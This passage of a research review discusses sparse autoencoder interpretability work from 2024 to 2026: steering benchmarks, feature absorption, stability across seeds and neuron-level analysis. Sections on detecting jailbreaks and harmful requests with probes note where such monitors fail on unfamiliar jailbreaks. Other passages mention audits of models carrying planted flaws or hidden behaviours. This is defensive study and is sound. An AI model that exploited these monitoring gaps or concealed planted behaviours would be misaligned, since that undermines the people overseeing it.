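| Linear probe | Adds the direction that a simple classifier uses | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The SAE-steered replies averaged 0.165, even at the best steering strength the researchers found. A reply with no zero on any of the three measures scores at least 1 overall, so at least 83.5 percent of these replies failed completely on at least one measure.

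DiffMean is the few-shot vector from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, built from more examples, 72 with the concept and 72 without. Templeton and colleagues had expected that such vectors might do as well as features if computed from more examples, and on Gemma they did slightly better. In the deeper layer of the larger model, DiffMean won only 52 percent of the time. Several other simple vectors, including the linear probe's direction, scored below the SAE features. The subtitle of *AxBench*, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is true of only some simple baselines.

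The gap between SAE features and prompting is much larger and grew with model size. Prompting averaged about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAE features scored about 0.16 to 0.17 on both. Larger models are better at following instructions, which helps prompting but not necessarily steering.

Unlike an SAE, DiffMean and ReFT-r1 need labelled examples. For the benchmark, a language model wrote these for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 examples cost less than one cent. This low cost weakens an economic argument for dictionary features, but only when someone already knows which concept they want. An SAE can also find unexpected concepts.

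### Was AxBench fair to the features?

Taking the concepts from feature labels helped the SAEs because it left out every concept for which the dictionary had no feature. But it also hurt them when a label was wrong, because the feature could steer the model toward something else and score zero, while a prompt could still follow the label perfectly. *AxBench* acknowledges that the automatic labels were often shallow, and that poor labels explained at least some of the SAEs' low scores.

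Another method was to choose the feature whose activity best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. This scored 0.157, slightly worse than choosing features by their original labels, so picking features that recognise a concept better did not improve steering.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation, distinguishing input features, which mainly respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. Dashboards prominently show the examples that activate each feature most strongly, so people who choose features from those examples will often choose input features.

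One such feature, in layer 8 of Gemma 2, activates strongly on the word "primary". When the researchers steered the model with it at a high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and related words, although other words activate it more strongly. Steered with this feature, the model continued the opening "She saw" with a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess".

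To find output features, Arad and colleagues calculate an **output score**:

1. They list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, much like the promoted tokens on a dashboard.
2. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,".
3. They increase the feature by ten times the strength of the most active feature in that prompt.
4. They find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as the next token, and record its rank *r* and its probability *p*.

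If *V* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, the steered model gets

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

The output score is this value minus the same quantity without steering. The term in parentheses is close to 1 for any token near the top of the list, so the score is roughly how likely the feature's own words become when someone turns the feature up. The hair feature scored 0.808 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. The calculation needs one extra run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

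In a random sample of features from all layers of the two Gemma models, about 60 percent scored below 0.01. When Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test on the larger model using only features that scored at least 0.1, the results improved in both layers.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
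| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their selected features with the scores in *AxBench*. In their own repeat of the test, selecting features raised the scores by about 86 percent in layer 20 and only 21 percent in layer 31. The rest of the improvement appeared before selection, and they suggest it came from different instructions or inconsistent scoring by the language model. If so, differences of a tenth or two between studies don't mean much.

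Selection also changes which concepts the test covers. The LoRA and prompting scores are averages over all the concepts, while the selected SAE score leaves out every concept whose feature failed the threshold. A higher average does not help someone who needs to steer toward one of the excluded concepts. The result still shows that a feature's effects are a better guide to steering than the texts that activate it, and that a minority of features steer much better than the AxBench average suggests.

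*Steering LLMs?*, the May 2026 paper that used clamping, focuses on the labels instead. The researchers matched features in two layers of the larger Gemma to tags that people had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For instance, a feature got the label "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They also chose a separate strength for each feature. For several forums, the resulting features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline from *AxBench*, though prompting was still better.

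Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so better labels and better matches between features and topics may matter as much as the distinction between input and output features. The tags were also simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and this simplicity improved the results for prompting too. As in the work by Arad and colleagues, the high scores are for a selected group, here up to 50 of the best matches from each forum.

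The researchers defended SAEs mainly as research tools. They called feature steering a form of "*controlled* damage", which made it less useful in a product, but thought it could help confirm what a feature represents.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Golden Gate Claude seems hard to reconcile with the AxBench scores. In November 2025, the Hugging Face article *The Eiffel Tower Llama* described an attempt to reproduce the demonstration with an open model and measure the results. The author steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the Eiffel Tower feature from the Neuronpedia session in the previous section, and scored the output on the three AxBench measures with a different language model as judge.

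The author first tried a range of steering strengths on 50 prompts. Below about 5, the model behaved normally and didn't mention the tower. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but its replies became less fluent and relevant. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, a little under twice the feature's highest observed activation and about half the typical length of an activation vector in that layer.

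On 400 new prompts, the steered model scored 0.44 out of 2 overall at this setting. An unsteered model scored 1.67 when its system prompt told it to include a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response. By the same reasoning as for AxBench, at least 56 percent of the steered replies scored zero on at least one criterion.

The averages for the separate measures hide this because the steered model's good scores often came in different replies. Some replies were fluent but ignored the tower, while others mentioned it but were incoherent. The model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency, which makes its output sound mediocre but usable.

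Clamping the feature, as Anthropic had done, produced more references to the tower than adding its direction, without making the replies worse. *AxBench* had reported the opposite for Gemma, so the better method may depend on the model or the concept. Making the model's word choice less random and penalizing repetition made the replies more fluent.

Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once brought only a slight further improvement. This is evidence against the idea that a single feature needs extreme values only because the features that usually activate with it are missing. The author suspected that the eight features might duplicate one another, and also that the search might have missed the best combination of steering strengths.

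The article doesn't explain why Golden Gate Claude worked so well. Claude 3 Sonnet may have tolerated steering better, or Anthropic may have found an unusually good feature. People also judged Golden Gate Claude by a different standard. They enjoyed it because it forced the bridge into everything, so a pretzel recipe with bricks and seawater entertained them. An AxBench judge would probably have given that recipe full marks for including the concept but lower marks for following instructions.

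### New tests in 2026

Ronge and colleagues reproduced Anthropic's basic results on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using open dictionaries for all 32 layers. Their main example was a coffee feature in layer 18. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the unsteered model continued with a margarita and the steered one with coffee. Steering with a negative value removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast.

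Other features were less reliable. One was labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also fired on photographic exposure, and suppressing it changed text about photography. Ronge and colleagues found that the results depended on the layer, the strength and the context, and concluded that the method often fell short of what safety-critical uses need. They relied on selected examples, so their work shows that such failures are easy to find but doesn't measure how common they are.

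*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features that were more active on relevant prompts than on neutral ones and had at least some effect on the model's output. Some still did not respond to steering at any strength tried, up to 20. In one 9-billion-parameter model, these unresponsive features made up 2.7 percent of the selected features in layer 20 and 46 percent in layer 36.

This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that output features are most common in later layers. Both could be right if late features need stronger steering but then have clearer effects. Ronge and colleagues also found that steering in late layers tended to do little, and got their best results in middle layers. For now, a feature's depth is a poor predictor of whether steering with it will work.

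Other researchers are looking for better ways to choose features in advance. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms across several tasks that picking the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to choose them. It recommends also considering features whose directions resemble that of a linear probe for the behaviour. This may improve steering, but training the probe requires labelled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

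*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) addresses the kind of side effects that Anthropic had found when steering its gender and abortion features. Its researchers used measurements made before steering to predict each feature's side effects, then screened out the features likely to cause them. The approach also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, which they added after testing three other models. But the pattern behind the predictions differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

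*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested SAE features and other steering methods on tasks closer to practical use, including reasoning and conversations in which a model uses software tools. Some of the instruction-following tasks sound trivial, such as answering in lowercase, avoiding commas or ending with "Hope this helps!". Across three models, prompting did better than every steering method at following such instructions and at completing the next step of a tool-use task.

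Cai and colleagues' tool-use results show that comparing methods on a single reply can be misleading. The model first had to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. Qwen3-8B made the right decision 42 percent of the time when steered with a vector based on the main direction of variation in its activations, compared with 40.5 percent when prompted. But the steered model succeeded at the follow-up only 16.25 percent of the time, compared with 24.5 percent for the prompted one.

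Prompting is still the leading method, and SAE features show no overall advantage over it in any of these benchmarks. On Gemma 2, carefully selected SAE features can perform nearly as well as some forms of fine-tuning. But most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and nobody outside Anthropic can run the same comparison on Claude.

*Steering LLMs?* says the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because companies train chat models specifically to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a direction represents a concept. It matters less to someone who just wants to control a model, since the training has already happened and the prompt costs almost nothing.

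Steering might still be worth its disadvantages where a prompt isn't enough. Golden Gate Claude kept returning to the bridge even when a user asked it to stop, whereas a user can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its system prompt. The AxBench steering test used ordinary instructions, so it didn't measure this kind of persistence. But fine-tuning also works without an instruction in the conversation, and every fine-tuning method in the benchmark scored far higher than SAE features.

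## Tests of whether features and their labels describe the model, 2024 to 2026

A feature that steers the model badly could still correctly describe something the model represents. People who look up features in a browser rely mainly on such descriptions, and two readers found problems with them in 2024. Robert AIZI, who had estimated that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits less than a tenth of that feature's activations, objected to naming features after their strongest examples. Joel Burget noticed that a "Rwanda" feature seemed not to fire on the word "Rwanda".

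Anyone can check AIZI's objection, which concerns specificity, by reading a feature's weaker examples. Burget's example concerns sensitivity, which the specificity scores in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper didn't measure. A feature could miss an obvious case for several reasons, and researchers soon found one that follows from how SAEs learn.

### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested SAE features on identifying a word's first letter, which is easy to check. In one Gemma Scope dictionary for the smallest Gemma 2 model, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81 out of 1, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the words it fires on that start with S) and recall (the share of words starting with S that it fires on). But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that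 word and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) identifies its first letter.

On "short", feature 1085 fires instead of feature 6510. It responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of 6510's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

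Zeroing feature 1085 hurt the model's answer about the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction before zeroing it. Feature 1085, the feature for "short", was therefore carrying the model's information about the first letter, which its label does not indicate.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Absorption arises when one concept always occurs with another, as "short" always occurs with "starts with S". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction **p** and "short" as a direction **q**, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then **p** + **q**, and a dictionary can reproduce it exactly in two ways.

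| Dictionary | Active on "short" | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| One entry for **p**, one for **q** | **p** at 1 and **q** at 1 | 2 |
| One entry for **p**, one for (**p** + **q**)/√2 | Only the combined entry, at √2 | About 1.41 |

Both options leave no error, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, which is the absorbed version. The encoder can easily keep the first entry inactive. With the template **p** − **q** and no bias, the match is 1 for **p** alone but 0 for **p** + **q**. Training also favours the absorbed version in an SAE that limits the number of active entries instead of their total strength, because that version needs one entry rather than two.

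The researchers confirmed this with four artificial features in a space of 50 dimensions. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a broader one, the SAE's entry for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present.

"A is for Absorption" reported absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds that others had published, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't remove it. Dictionaries with few active features per token tended to have first-letter features that were specific but missed many words. With many active features per token, the first-letter features tended to catch more of the right words but also fire on words that began with other letters. No dictionary identified first letters as well as the linear probe did.

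First letters are convenient for testing because a program can check every word. No one has a similar set of correct labels for deception or bias, so an auditor would find it much harder to tell which cases a "deception" feature misses because other features respond instead. Absorption might also explain some of the results of Anthropic's July 2024 test, where other features often responded to passages that the "brain sciences" feature had missed, but Anthropic didn't test for absorption.

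Newer training methods reduce absorption, and one variant, the Matryoshka SAE, appears to reduce it substantially. Researchers were still working on the problem in May 2026, when *Tree SAE* used the same first-letter test to evaluate another design.

### Detecting known concepts

A practical way to judge features is to use them as detectors and compare them with a standard method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or a name belongs to a basketball player. They used activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

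For each task, the SAE method selected the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a simple classifier on them. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the original activations. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

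With so many methods and tasks, some SAE classifier would look best somewhere by luck. The researchers therefore chose a method for each task without using the test results, by taking the one with the best AUC on separate validation data. They did this once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than when SAE classifiers were excluded.

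The researchers had expected features to help more under difficult conditions, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They tested classifiers with as few as two training examples, with classes split as unevenly as 5 and 95 percent, and with up to half of the training labels randomly flipped. On average, SAE classifiers had no advantage in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, SAE classifiers often did worse than the baseline.

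The labels helped explain why. To detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", the classifier used eight features. One was labeled "mentions of living rooms", while another was labeled as responding to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the features by relevance, using only their labels. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the altered sentences by 0.024. The labels were therefore accurate enough to identify an accidental pattern, although the baseline needed less correction of this kind.

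### Harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a task closer to safety work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful user requests, including those containing a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals.

For the final test, the researchers deliberately used different jailbreaks from those in training. Both sets of prompts also included harmless requests that looked harmful, and these differed too. For example, a training prompt might ask how many words a harmful text contained, while a test prompt might ask the model to repeat the text in capitals. The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for the final test, with activations from the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

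A linear probe on the activations scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts properly. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did worse on the unfamiliar ones. This was the reverse of what the team had predicted.

The researchers suspected that the dictionaries lacked chat-specific features, since their training text contained no replies from the model. Further training on real chats closed only about half the gap.

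The team also tested the effect of reconstruction error by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the choice of features no longer mattered. This made almost no difference on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the AUC fell by 0.048, to about 0.95. The probe ranked roughly one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round, instead of one in 1,000. Some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent was therefore in the part of the activation that the dictionary left out.

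Smith and colleagues found SAE features useful for checking their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team used this finding to fix the data before training the probes, which outperformed the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts on which a linear probe responded most strongly.

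The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority. The probing results alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had also reported disappointing results for steering and for removing dangerous knowledge. Smith and colleagues thought SAEs would have produced clear successes by then if they were a major advance. They expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, but not to be a "game-changer", and suspected the field had invested too much in them.

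Anthropic's interpretability team later moved away from complete decomposition. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had turned toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. His reasons included the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

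### Replies to Google DeepMind

One reader thought the comparison between probes and SAEs was unfair because it started from a human concept. The model might use a slightly different concept, which the reader called "schmarmful intent". A probe trained on human labels would find the best match for the human concept, while an SAE might correctly find the model's concept. The reader suggested testing whether features could predict the model's next action, such as refusing a request.

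This is a good objection if the question is whether features describe the model, but someone who has to block harmful requests still needs the human concept. The reconstruction is supposed to preserve the whole activation, whatever concepts the model uses, so the objection doesn't easily explain the result of the probe on the reconstruction.

Another reader warned against treating linear probes as descriptions of the model. In 2023 experiments, the reader's group had found that probe directions classified well, mostly by fitting accidental patterns, but were useless for steering. Subtracting one class's average activations from the other's gave directions that worked for both.

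Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that people should change their minds if they had seen SAEs as a step toward a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents. But Marks had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms, and thought that even a vague understanding could be useful.

Marks gave the example of a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and learns to rely on gender. If researchers have no data that separates gender from profession, they can't train a probe for gender alone, but they can look through the features the classifier uses and remove those about gender. He acknowledged that simply deleting certain words also worked well on this task. Another participant doubted that researchers would lack such data in practice if they put as much effort into collecting it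 as into interpretability.

### Features of an untrained model

The detection tests compare features with other methods, but they don't show whether the features come from what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on untrained models.

The researchers started with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they made copies with random weights and also used the version from before training began. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, so that the same token produced a different input each time it appeared. They then sampled 100 features from each sparse autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to write labels for them. To score a label, they gave Llama texts with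 certain tokens marked and had it predict whether the feature fired on those tokens.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The difference between the trained and random versions was clearer in smaller models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores differed between their one-layer model and a randomised copy.

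Leo Gao, who led the work on OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, blamed the methods for evaluating SAEs. He said he would "strongly bet" that well-trained features from random networks were much worse than those from real language models. Other researchers pointed out that a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can easily learn features for single words. These features score highly because a label such as "fires on the word 'nature'" is easy to apply.

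Measurements by Heap and colleagues support this explanation. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers contain more abstract features. In random models, features were mostly active on one or a few tokens at every depth.

So the experiment is stronger evidence against the scores than against the features. A high score on a dashboard means the label predicts when the feature fires, at least on the texts tested, but the feature may reflect only which word is present. An average score for a whole dictionary can be even more misleading. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which nearly all the features respond to particular word pairs and score very well, while a few uninterpretable features that fire constantly account for most of the reconstruction. They recommend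 weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

### The same data with another random seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a number called the seed. If a dictionary listed the model's own concepts, another seed should produce much the same list in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner.

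Separate training runs shared only 30 percent of their features for a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent for a dictionary of about 33,000 features trained on the smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in an average dictionary appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. Someone browsing that second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the first feature was missing.

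Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a universal list of the features a model uses. Their numbers may not carry over to Claude 3 Sonnet, because they found that the type of SAE Anthropic used, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, was more consistent. Earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries of that type had found more than 90 percent overlap. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's were far larger than any in these tests.

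*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that important features are more reliable than others. The researchers trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average feature reappeared in about 75 percent of runs.

The researchers compared the most and least stable features by removing them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction and the model's predictions became. Unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage.

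The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 percent of the labels for stable ones. Labels for stable features more often described phrases or broader groups of meanings. GPT-5 was 88 percent accurate at telling from the label alone whether a feature was stable. Visitors to a feature browser therefore have some reason to be more suspicious of features that seem to detect word fragments.

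The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so they weren't just noise. Similarly, one can describe a position on a map by its distance east and north or by its distance northeast and northwest. Each run seems to produce different axes for the same region. If so, the region is a property of the model, but the separate features that a browser lists for it depend partly on the random seed.

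Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs and built new dictionaries from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. Instability may therefore be partly fixable, at least in a model as small as GPT-2.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

The tests by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Google DeepMind began with a concept and looked for features that matched it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong use for SAEs, because people who already know the concept can write a prompt or train a probe. They consider SAEs more useful for finding concepts people don't already know, because a dictionary lists many candidates that nobody had to think of beforehand.

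In one example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on news headlines can run an SAE on many headlines, see which features predict clicks, and read their labels. The candidates include protests, instructions for doing something, and economic inequality. The researcher can use the same method to look for concepts that distinguish the parties' speeches in the US Congress, such as criticism of Congress for doing nothing. The researcher may already be familiar with these concepts without knowing that they matter for the question.

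The argument explains the pattern of results well, although some of the same researchers ran the headline study and there were few successes. It doesn't establish that features describe the model. In the headline study, the SAE describes *texts*, and its features could predict clicks well even if the language model didn't use them in its own computation. Smith and colleagues similarly observed that they had learned about their data from their question-mark feature.

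The exercise Amodei cited, which Marks and colleagues published in March 2025, is more relevant to the model itself. Teams searched a model for a planted flaw without knowing what it was, so they couldn't simply train a probe for it. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to have an advantage in this situation. Smith and colleagues, despite their own results, were particularly enthusiastic about using SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour in this way.

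The exercise is only one case, and it does not show whether the teams needed features. Replies to Google DeepMind also questioned whether features are needed to search for unknown concepts in general. Methods that use only a model's outputs can also suggest hypotheses, without training a dictionary first.

### Back to single neurons

Anthropic (2023) justified dictionary learning by arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Several groups challenged that premise in late 2026.

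Cammarata, who helped start both the study of mixed neurons in image models and OpenAI's automatic labelling project, now thinks researchers misread the early evidence. He retrained Inception v1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version.

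He explains most of the remaining apparent mixtures as growth from one meaning into related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron's examples might think it detected two unrelated things.

He estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, but warns that the figure depends on how one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It is a matter of judgement whether that is one job or several, and how much weight to give weak activations. AIZI had raised much the same issue about the bridge feature.

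A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many alternative MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. Random text makes this a fairly easy test, as it did for the labels of GPT-2's neurons. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired.

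inneratom-ai objected that the 92.2 percent figure leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. With that included, the model was keeping about 18 percent of its active neurons rather than 8 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons also looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before the neurons saw them. And testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to their unpublished designs, though some of the work probably does.

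Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it seem unrelated, and its automatic label doesn't mention John. This is another example of the difference between input and output features, and it shows that labels based on what activates a neuron can make its role look less coherent than it is.

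They also addressed the objection that models spread facts over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it. That may explain why Huang and colleagues found no evidence in 2023 that changing a single neuron had the effect its label suggested.

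These results weaken the original case for dictionaries of MLP activations, though the 2023 observations may have been right for the small models and simpler tools of the time. Neurons have some clear advantages as units because they are part of the model. They don't change with the seed of an SAE or leave a reconstruction error, and there is no sparsity penalty to cause absorption. But people still have to label neurons correctly, and the residual stream, which the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries described, has no neurons.

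In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their activating texts, labels and outputs, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword search but had the familiar weakness of usually doing worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 percent figure.
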